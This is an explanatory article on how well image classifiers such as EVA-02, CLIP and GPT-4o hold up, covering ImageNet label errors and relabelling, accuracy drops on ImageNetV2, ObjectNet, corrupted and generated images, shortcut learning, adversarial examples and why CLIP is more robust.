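The review could overstate the models' accuracy because Vasudevan and colleagues checked only answers that didn't match the existing labels. If a model's answer and the label were wrong in the same way, the answer was counted as correct and nobody looked at the picture. Beyer and colleagues could miss the same errors, because they kept the original label without review wherever all their models agreed with it. Finding these errors requires people to check all the images, including those where the models and the labels agree.

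### Relabelling 31,250 images

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, did this for 625 of the 1,000 categories. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts cannot label reliably, but kept the dogs. Trained annotators named every listed object in each of the 31,250 validation images or recorded that there was none. They could see 20 model suggestions, which helped them remember the categories but may have influenced their labels.

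| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the original one | 16,177 | 51.8% |
| One valid label, a different one | 1,894 | 6.1% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 10,756 | 34.4% |
| Several valid labels, without the original | 1,078 | 3.5% |
| No valid label | 1,345 | 4.3% |

Several labels were valid for 37.9% of the images, about twice the share that Shankar and colleagues had found. The original label was not valid for nearly 14% of the images. The organisers' check in 2014 had estimated that 0.3% of labels were wrong.

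Kisel and colleagues used the new labels to compare conventional classifiers with five multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and reply in words. The best-known was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike a classifier, it needs the 1,000 category names in its instructions, and on 5.3% of the images its reply was not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, gave unlisted replies on over a quarter of the images. Earlier studies had counted such replies as wrong, but Kisel and colleagues replaced each with the listed name closest to it in meaning, as measured by a program that turns text into numbers.

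A multimodal model's reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the images and answer choices were presented. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random categories, and 90.7% of the time when they were categories that a good classifier tends to confuse with it. With all 1,000 category names to choose from, its accuracy was 74.7%. When the images were ordered so that each request contained ten from the same category, GPT-4o tended to give them all the same name, and its accuracy on the original labels rose from 76% to 86%.

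With the full list and pictures in random order, GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the original labels and 82.4% on the new ones. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1% and 90.0%. The new labels therefore narrowed the gap from almost 14 points to under 8.

Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from the scoring. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for the 1,345 images that had no valid label, which could account for up to 4.3 percentage points of any model's improvement. Without those images, GPT-4o scores 81.6% and EVA-02 scores 89.6% on the new labels, and the gap between them barely changes. Kisel and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o only because technical problems prevented a reliable test of GPT-5, so GPT-4o's score doesn't show the limit of what multimodal models can do now.

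### How a classifier learns the key's mistakes

EVA-02 had the highest overall accuracy of the 13 models, but it came twelfth on the 1,894 images whose only valid label differs from the original. It gave the corrected label for just 26.8% of them. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns cover images with a single valid label.

| Model | All images, original labels | All images, new labels | Original label confirmed | Original label replaced |
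|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 95.1% | 27.2% |
| DINOv3, with ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 85.6% | 92.5% | 27.1% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1% | 87.1% | 92.6% | 33.9% |
| DINOv3, with category names only | 81.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 39.0% |

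This reversal probably arises because ImageNet's training and test images come from the same searches and the same kind of voting, and so have similar faults. Better recognition alone would not produce it. If many training pictures of domestic ferrets are labelled "black-footed ferret", training rewards a network for giving domestic ferrets that label. The network then scores points for doing so on test images with the same mistake.

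Kisel and colleagues built two classifiers from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. The first compares the photograph with the names of the categories and never uses ImageNet's labels. The second finds the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and uses their labels. The second uses a much larger network and is more accurate overall, but on the images with replaced labels it scores nine points lower than the first, almost the same as EVA-02. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size, but the larger one would be expected to score higher.

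The published totals can also be used to calculate how often a model repeated mistakes in the original labels. EVA-02 matched the original label on 90.1% of the images, but its answer was correct under both sets of labels on only 84.4%. In the other cases, about 1,800 images, it gave the original label even though the annotators had rejected that label and found a valid one. The annotators did this for 2,972 images in all, so EVA-02 repeated the original mistake on about 61% of them. The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-4o. Some of these answers are natural confusions that any model might make, so the 23-point difference between the models is a better indication than the 61% of what EVA-02 learned from the original labels.

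The corrected labels have errors too. In a second round, annotators saw the original label, the corrected label and the answers of two models, without knowing which was which. Kisel and colleagues analysed the images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the correction, about half of the 1,894. Annotators judged the correction completely wrong in 50.6% of these cases. At least a quarter of all the single-label corrections were therefore wrong, so the figure of 26.8% does not reliably measure how often EVA-02 is right on these images.

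The ranking is more robust than the percentage because it also appears with better labels. An expert relabelled 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, and rejected the original label for 47 of them. EVA-02 matched the expert's label on 27 of those 47, GPT-4o on 35, and the largest SigLIP 2, a model trained to match pictures with text, on 42. On the 112 pictures whose original label the expert confirmed, the three models were within five points of each other. The sample of 47 is small and covers only one family of animals, but the expert's labels avoid the larger study's main weakness.

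### What the last few points of accuracy measure

In the 625 relabelled categories, the original label is valid for 86.2% of the images. A classifier can score higher than that on the original labels only by giving answers that the annotators rejected. EVA-02 scores 90.1%, so at least about four points of its score come from matching original labels that appear to be wrong. The 86.2% figure will change as people correct the new labels, and it may be different for the wild animals that Kisel and colleagues left out. Even so, the 0.1-point lead that Vasudevan and colleagues report for CoCa (91.0% top-1 accuracy) over Greedy Soups (90.9%) is far too small to show that CoCa recognises objects better.

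Large differences in top-1 accuracy are still informative. Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy rose almost linearly with multi-label accuracy across their 72 models, so a model at 85% on the original labels is better at the task than one at 70%. Newer models also make fewer obvious mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets get 10 to 25 of them right, while CoCa, after training on ImageNet's labels, gets 42.

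The last few percentage points of accuracy are much weaker as a measure of safety. Greedy Soups made a third fewer real mistakes than the vision transformer, but the proportion of those mistakes that were major was statistically indistinguishable between the two models. Vasudevan and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models eliminate the major mistakes first. Greedy Soups also made 170 apparent mistakes on images that the vision transformer had got right. An engineer who replaces one network with a more accurate one therefore gets some new errors, and has to look at the images to find out whether any matter.

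## How far does accuracy fall on images from elsewhere?

Classifiers lose accuracy even on new photographs meant to match the originals. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's validation set using the original procedure, every classifier they tested did worse on the new version, ImageNetV2. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 candidates for one category and selected those that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object.

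The researchers also put some of ImageNet's validation images in the grids, which gave them selection frequencies for both old and new images. For each category, they drew ten new images with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones, then removed wrong labels by hand. The finished set has 10,000 images.

Top-1 accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best network's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% of the best contest entry of 2013. By that measure, the drop from changing the photographs was about as large as the gain from five years of research. The table shows top-1 accuracy for six of the classifiers, with their rank among all those tested.

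| Classifier | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

### Overfitting or harder pictures?

Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. If *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ the distributions they come from, then

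$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_D-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{D'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the effect of overfitting to the test set. A network that developers keep adjusting until it does well on the same 50,000 images may do better on those images than on others like them. The distribution gap appears if the recreated collection process produces harder images than the original did. The generalisation gap comes from chance in which images are selected. With 10,000 images, chance would move a score by no more than two points either way at 99.99% confidence, so it cannot account for the drop.

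Overfitting was the obvious suspect, but the rankings tell against it. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. On new photographs they would then have lost the most, and some older networks would have overtaken them. In fact the order hardly changed, and a straight line predicts most of the new scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

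For AlexNet, the formula gives 1.11 × 56.5 − 20.2, or 42.5%, and the measured accuracy was 44.0%. For ResNet-152, it gives 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The predicted loss is 14.0 points for AlexNet but 11.6 for ResNet-152.

The slope of 1.11 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19) means each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. Overfitting that grew with each generation of networks would have pushed the slope below 1. Recht and colleagues do not rule out a milder kind of overfitting, in which every network lost about the same number of points because of tuning, since a uniform loss would leave both the slope and the ranking unchanged.

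PNASNet is more accurate than AlexNet, but its error grew by a larger factor on the new images. It rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, a factor of 1.6, while AlexNet's rose from 43.5% to 56.0%, a factor of 1.3. Recht and colleagues nevertheless describe more accurate networks as coping better with new images, which a slope above 1 also seems to imply.

The researchers' own illustration of why the scores fall on a line points the same way. Suppose that each image has a difficulty and each network a skill *s*, and that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that

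$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder images raise *μ*, which lowers the number in brackets by the same amount for every network, so the order of the networks stays the same. But the curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%, so a strong network loses fewer percentage points than a middling one. Converting the published accuracies back through the curve gives a drop of 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. PNASNet, the better network, lost slightly more on this scale, so the slope above 1 is weak evidence that higher accuracy makes a network more robust.

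### How the selection of pictures produced much of the drop

The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, and accuracy depends heavily on how the pictures are chosen. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, but the classifiers' average accuracy is 14 percentage points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest.

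| How the researchers chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The matched set was built to have the same average selection frequency as the original images, 71%, and so to be no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that it was harder because ten workers are too few to measure a single picture's selection frequency exactly.

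They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the first pile, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. The candidates from Flickr were like the second pile because most were poorer pictures than ImageNet's, which had already passed a selection. A candidate with a high score from ten workers was therefore more likely to owe it to luck than an ImageNet picture with the same score.

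To test this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet's originals and 80.7% for the new pictures meant to match them. The researchers then estimated how the classifiers would have done if both sets had the same mix of frequencies. A simple reweighting cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Ten workers had been too few, and even 40 leave some noise, so they also corrected for that. One correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and the one they prefer reduced it to 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5). With the preferred correction, the slope of the line was 1.01, so better networks no longer appeared to have an advantage.

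The size of the correction depends on a statistical model of how the workers behave, but the bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy measurements cause the bias.

The correction changes the explanation of the drop more than its practical meaning. The classifiers still got those pictures wrong, and they were ordinary photographs with correct labels. They weren't much harder for careful people, since the five trained participants in Shankar and colleagues' study stayed within a point of their original scores on them. A slightly less obvious view of an object is enough to lower a network's accuracy by several points, and a robot's position determines what view its camera gets.

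### Household objects in odd positions

People who post photographs online usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided these habits by paying 5,982 workers to photograph things in their own homes, in a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), from one of three viewpoints and in one of 50 rotations. Workers lined each object up with an animated box that their phone displayed in the required position. The instructions almost never included a picture of the object, to avoid steering workers towards typical examples.

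The workers sent in 95,824 photographs and the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs showed screens, taken by workers who did not own the object. The test covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 pictures in those 113 categories.

On the shared categories, six networks from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018) scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got only 29% right. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary check, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

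Retraining on a few ObjectNet pictures helped less than similar retraining had on other collections. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per category, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per category had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. With 64 ObjectNet pictures per category, accuracy reached 50%.

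Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the three things they varied. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the viewpoint. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each category before averaging. With about 40 pictures per category and room, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst rooms. This problem affects the share of the fall assigned to each cause, but not the size of the overall fall.

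Clutter is another possible cause. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objects that the test gave classifiers whole scenes with several objects instead of giving them the target object alone or using detectors. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that he found cutting out the object first substantially reduces the drop. Barbu and colleagues had described their objects as centred and rarely hidden, and many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji's complaint is fair for a classifier trained to give one answer per picture, but it matters little for a household robot, which would first need some way to find the object and cut it out.

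All six networks were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so their scores apply to the technology of 2019 and not to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

### Damaged pictures and deliberately hard ones

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, keeps ImageNet's photographs and damages them. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Because AlexNet serves as the yardstick, the usual measure of how badly a classifier degrades is a ratio. For one kind of corruption *c*, it is

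$$\text{relative error}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{0}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{0}\right)}$$

where *E*₀ is the error on undamaged pictures and *E* with the subscripts *c* and *s* is the error at strength *s*. Suppose blur raises a network's error from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% as it gets stronger, and AlexNet's from 43% to 53%, 63%, 73%, 83% and 93%. The increases add up to 150 points for both, so the ratio is 1, although the network is 23 points more accurate than AlexNet at every strength. A low ratio therefore means that a classifier degrades slowly, and a user still needs to know where it started.

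ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. That network therefore scores close to zero, and similar networks share many of its mistakes. Because of this selection, a score on ImageNet-A does not estimate accuracy on images as they naturally occur, but it does show whether a newer model can classify images that an older one could not.

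Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report recent results for these tests in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* They started from a mid-sized version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They compared more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model or its answers using the unlabelled pictures it is given in use. The last column of the table gives the highest score that any method reached on each test. The five scores come from three different methods.

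| Test images | CLIP unchanged | Best adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 46.1% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-C, average | 25.5% | 30.9% |

On ImageNetV2, CLIP still loses 5.9 points, but Recht and colleagues' trend line predicts a loss of 12.9 for a network of its accuracy. Researchers call accuracy above the predicted level effective robustness. On ImageNet-A, CLIP gets nearly half the pictures right, while the network used to define the test fails almost completely. ImageNet-A uses only 200 of the 1,000 categories, which makes guessing easier, so CLIP's drop from 66.7% to 47.9% understates the difficulty of the pictures. The loss on damaged pictures is still 41 points. CLIP dates from 2021 and also comes in larger versions, so none of these scores is a record.

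Adaptation is a doubtful solution when no one can predict how new images will differ from the training data. The BCA method raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 56.1%, but lowered it on damaged images from 25.5% to 3.9%. BATCLIP, the best method for damaged images, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than a percentage point. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single approach works best for every kind of shift.

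Milder damage reduces accuracy less. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of change to images, at strengths chosen to resemble everyday image editing. Blurring like that caused by frosted glass reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on a vision foundation model by 9.4%. Across all nine kinds, CLIP versions built as vision transformers were more stable than those built as residual networks of similar size.

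### Snow that gets heavier

Digital noise at a few fixed strengths is a crude stand-in for weather. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic changes that increase smoothly. For each combination of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes, they trained a small add-on to the generator that applies the change, such as "in heavy snow", by an adjustable amount. The add-on acts only after the first quarter of the generating process, when the picture's layout has formed, so the object stays in place as the snow increases. Six of the changes are weather or dust, and eight are styles such as cartoon, painting or tattoo.

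Strong changes can destroy the object in a picture, and counting those pictures as failures would be unfair, so the researchers filtered them out automatically. People who checked the remaining pictures judged that about 1% no longer showed the right object. The final collection has 192,168 pictures, divided equally among the unchanged version and five strengths of change.

For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gives a wrong answer. In snow, failures accumulate gradually as the strength increases. In the cartoon style, many pictures fail at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet category and the classifiers switch to it. An operator deciding when a system should stop can see a gradual decline coming and set a limit, but tests on mild versions give little warning of a sudden collapse.

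Which classifier performs best can also depend on the strength of the change. When pictures were made to look more like paintings, a standard vision transformer did better at low strengths than the other classifiers tested, but worse at high ones. An average across strengths, or a test at only one, would not show this.

Averaged over all changes, the relative error defined above was 0.93 for that transformer, 0.79 for ResNet-152, 0.69 for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and 0.61 for DeiT3, a transformer of the same size with a more modern training procedure. The gap between the two transformers is larger than the gap between the two convolutional networks, so the training procedure seems to matter at least as much as the type of network. Training on more labelled pictures, from the full ImageNet, reduced the first transformer's relative error from 0.93 to 0.72. Training it first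 without labels, on only the usual ImageNet pictures, reduced it to 0.64.

Generated snow may reduce accuracy less than real snow does. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of object and tested it on both generated pictures and real photographs taken in bad weather. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% on the generated pictures up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, most of all in fog. Its accuracy on the real photographs was lower than on any of the generated ones. The researchers suspect that the real photographs also differ in sharpness, size and noise, which often change together outdoors.

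### New hospitals and new camera sites

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, covers differences between training and test data that occur in actual use. In one dataset, iWildCam, a program must name the animal in pictures from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild to photograph passing animals. The test pictures come from different cameras from the training pictures, and some species are much more common than others. In Camelyon17, a program must decide whether a piece of tissue on a microscope slide contains a tumour, and the test slides come from a different hospital. In fMoW, a set of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images, and some regions have far fewer images than others.

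Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested general-purpose models on all three without further training. GPT-4o, the best of them on animals, named 52% correctly. It scored 26% on the satellite images and 58% on the tumour slides, where guessing would score about 50%. Its smaller version scored 65% on the slides. The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. Another model, InstructBLIP, scored from 50% to 68% on the slides depending on the phrasing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

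Networks that learned from each dataset's own training pictures did much better. A vision transformer trained first on ImageNet and then on these pictures averaged 71% over the three datasets, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. Its training pictures included the same kinds of animals, tumours and satellite images as the test pictures, but came from other cameras, hospitals and years. All these scores are for the shifted pictures alone, so they reflect both the difficulty of the task and the accuracy lost by moving to a new site. To measure that loss, a developer would also need to test the same network on new pictures from the old sites.

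Jeon and colleagues also compared 26 methods to find out what helps. They used the three field datasets and five others in which they could control the shift, for example by linking background colour to object shape in training but not in testing. Several shifts at once usually did more harm than one, but a misleading link of this kind did so much harm alone that adding other shifts made little difference.

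The simplest measures worked best. A small residual network trained beforehand on ImageNet averaged 61.6% on the field data, compared with 53.9% without this pretraining. Randomly altering the training images, for example by changing their colours or tilting them, raised the average to as much as 70.3%. Invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to make networks ignore features that change from place to place, averaged 57.9% with pretraining, lower than the 61.6% from pretraining alone.

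## Why does accuracy fall, and has web-scale training fixed it?

A network can lower its training error by using any feature that correlates with a label. If most training pictures of cows show grass, grass becomes evidence for "cow". Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut also works on test pictures from the same source, so the test score doesn't reveal it. Accuracy falls on pictures where the cue and the object no longer appear together.

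Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 of camels, 950 of them on sand. A network that uses only the ground to tell them apart gets 95% right, both on these pictures and on new ones from the same source. On a farm where every cow stands on sand, it gets all the cows wrong. The shortcut also makes the network slower to learn features of the animals themselves. Once it relies on the ground, only 100 of the 2,000 pictures still produce errors large enough to push it strongly towards those features.

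### Texture, background and pose

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated one such shortcut in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the object by its outline, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified it by its texture. They then trained the same type of network on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and it relied much more on outlines. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design. It probably explains some of the accuracy lost to blur and noise, which destroy fine texture but leave the outline visible.

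Backgrounds are another source of shortcuts. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained networks on camera-trap pictures and found that the networks identified animals much less reliably at sites missing from the training data. A fixed camera photographs the same scene for months, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from ImageNet pictures onto backgrounds from other categories, which lowered accuracy. When they removed the object, networks could still often guess the category from the background.

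Alcorn and colleagues, in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), rotated 3D models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, and rendered an image of each orientation. Networks that recognised the bus in its usual orientation misidentified it in most others, often with high confidence. Photo collections contain few of these unusual views. Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, in *Every9D-22M* (2026), plotted the camera directions in two standard collections for estimating object orientation and found them sharply concentrated at the angles from which people usually take photographs.

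### Very small, deliberate changes

Someone who knows a network's weights can also change its answer by altering every pixel slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. They are possible because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose the lead of one class over another were a simple weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights *w*ᵢ. If an attacker may change each value by at most *ε*, the largest possible change in the lead is

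$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the lead of one label over another is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight has a size of 0.0001. An attacker who changes each value by 1, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and chooses the direction of each change to reduce the lead can cut it by about 15. That would overturn the 10.3-point lead of Samoyed over papillon in the earlier example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the lead by only 0.04, so good results on random noise are little evidence that a network can resist an attack. Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes are very small, and an attacker can use the calculation from training to find which way to change each value.

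The main defence is to train the network on attacked pictures, which usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones. Developers measure resistance to attack in two ways. Tested accuracy is the share of pictures that the network still gets right under the best known attacks, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy counts only pictures for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack, so it can understate the network's resistance. Both figures apply only to changes up to a stated size, so they don't cover a different viewpoint or a sticker on a road sign, which changes many pixels by far more. CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, despite being trained on 400 million pictures.

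### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. The match between a picture's list *x* and a text's list *t* is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

Training uses batches of pictures with their captions from the web. In a batch of *N* pairs, the program compares every picture with every caption, and the weights change so that each picture matches its own caption better than the others. For picture *i*, the quantity to be lowered is

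$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the match between picture *i* and caption *j*, and *τ* is a number that controls how strongly the training punishes near misses. A matching formula does the same for each caption. Because it contrasts true pairs with false ones, this is known as a contrastive loss.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a Samoyed", and the model picks the text that best matches the picture. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Users can also change the categories without retraining the model.

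### Measuring effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to subtract the advantage that more accurate networks usually have on shifted pictures anyway. If the function *β* is the trend line, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

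For a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, Recht and colleagues' line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 (1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2). ResNet-101 and a large version of CLIP both have that ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 scores 64.3%, while CLIP scores 70.1%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.7 points, the amount by which it exceeds the prediction. The table gives the top-1 accuracies OpenAI published for the two models.

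| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The ImageNet-A comparison overstates CLIP's advantage, because that test consists of images misclassified by a network closely related to ResNet-101. ObjectNet is a fairer test, and on it ResNet-101 loses 44 points and CLIP only 4, although ObjectNet has fewer categories than ImageNet, so scores on the two are only roughly comparable. On ImageNetV2, the closest of these tests to the original, CLIP only halves the usual loss, from 11.9 points to 6.1.

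A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. If ResNet-101 is made to guess at random on a fifth of all pictures, its accuracy falls to 61.0% on ImageNet and 51.4% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 47.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model at 61.0% on ImageNet, so the altered network has an effective robustness of about 4 points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted pictures that a modification produces. Here it is −12.9 points. A useful modification should score well on both measures, but none of the study's 204 models had large values of both. That was the state of the field just before CLIP, which is why CLIP's results attracted so much attention.

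### Which part of the training made CLIP more robust?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways at once, so its scores alone cannot show which of them helped. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording of the category texts and the contrastive loss.

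Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation. Training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy on both the original and shifted tests, so the model moves down the trend line relating the two accuracies but stays on it.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures from Flickr. They trained one group of models to match these pictures with their text and another to predict their ordinary labels. Both groups had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Starting with OpenAI's already trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the best caption variant they compared reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only with much more training.

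Fang and colleagues then used 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. They also trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify using the 11% of pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's, although it had no language model.

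The remaining explanations, category texts and contrastive training, also failed. In over a hundred trials with different category texts, some with random words added, any gain in effective robustness was the kind that random guessing produces. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training pictures accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on a wide variety of pictures without labelling each one from a fixed list. Dünkel and colleagues found that a transformer gained more from training without labels on ImageNet's own pictures than from a larger labelled collection, which is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. But they measured how quickly accuracy declines rather than accuracy above a trend line, so the two findings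 do not directly conflict.

### Better generalisation or familiar test pictures?

Varied training pictures could help because a network that has seen objects in many settings learns features that also work in new ones. They could also help because the web contains pictures like those in the tests. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of sketches. If familiarity explains the gain, CLIP's scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle kinds of pictures it has not seen. Fang and colleagues' experiments do not show which explanation is right, since the gain would come from the training pictures in either case.

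Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the explanation in two studies. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they retrained CLIP without the web pictures that closely resembled those in the shifted tests. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies explain only part of the result. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they sorted pictures by style instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, which suggests that seeing a style in training matters a great deal, even when no training picture closely resembles the test picture.

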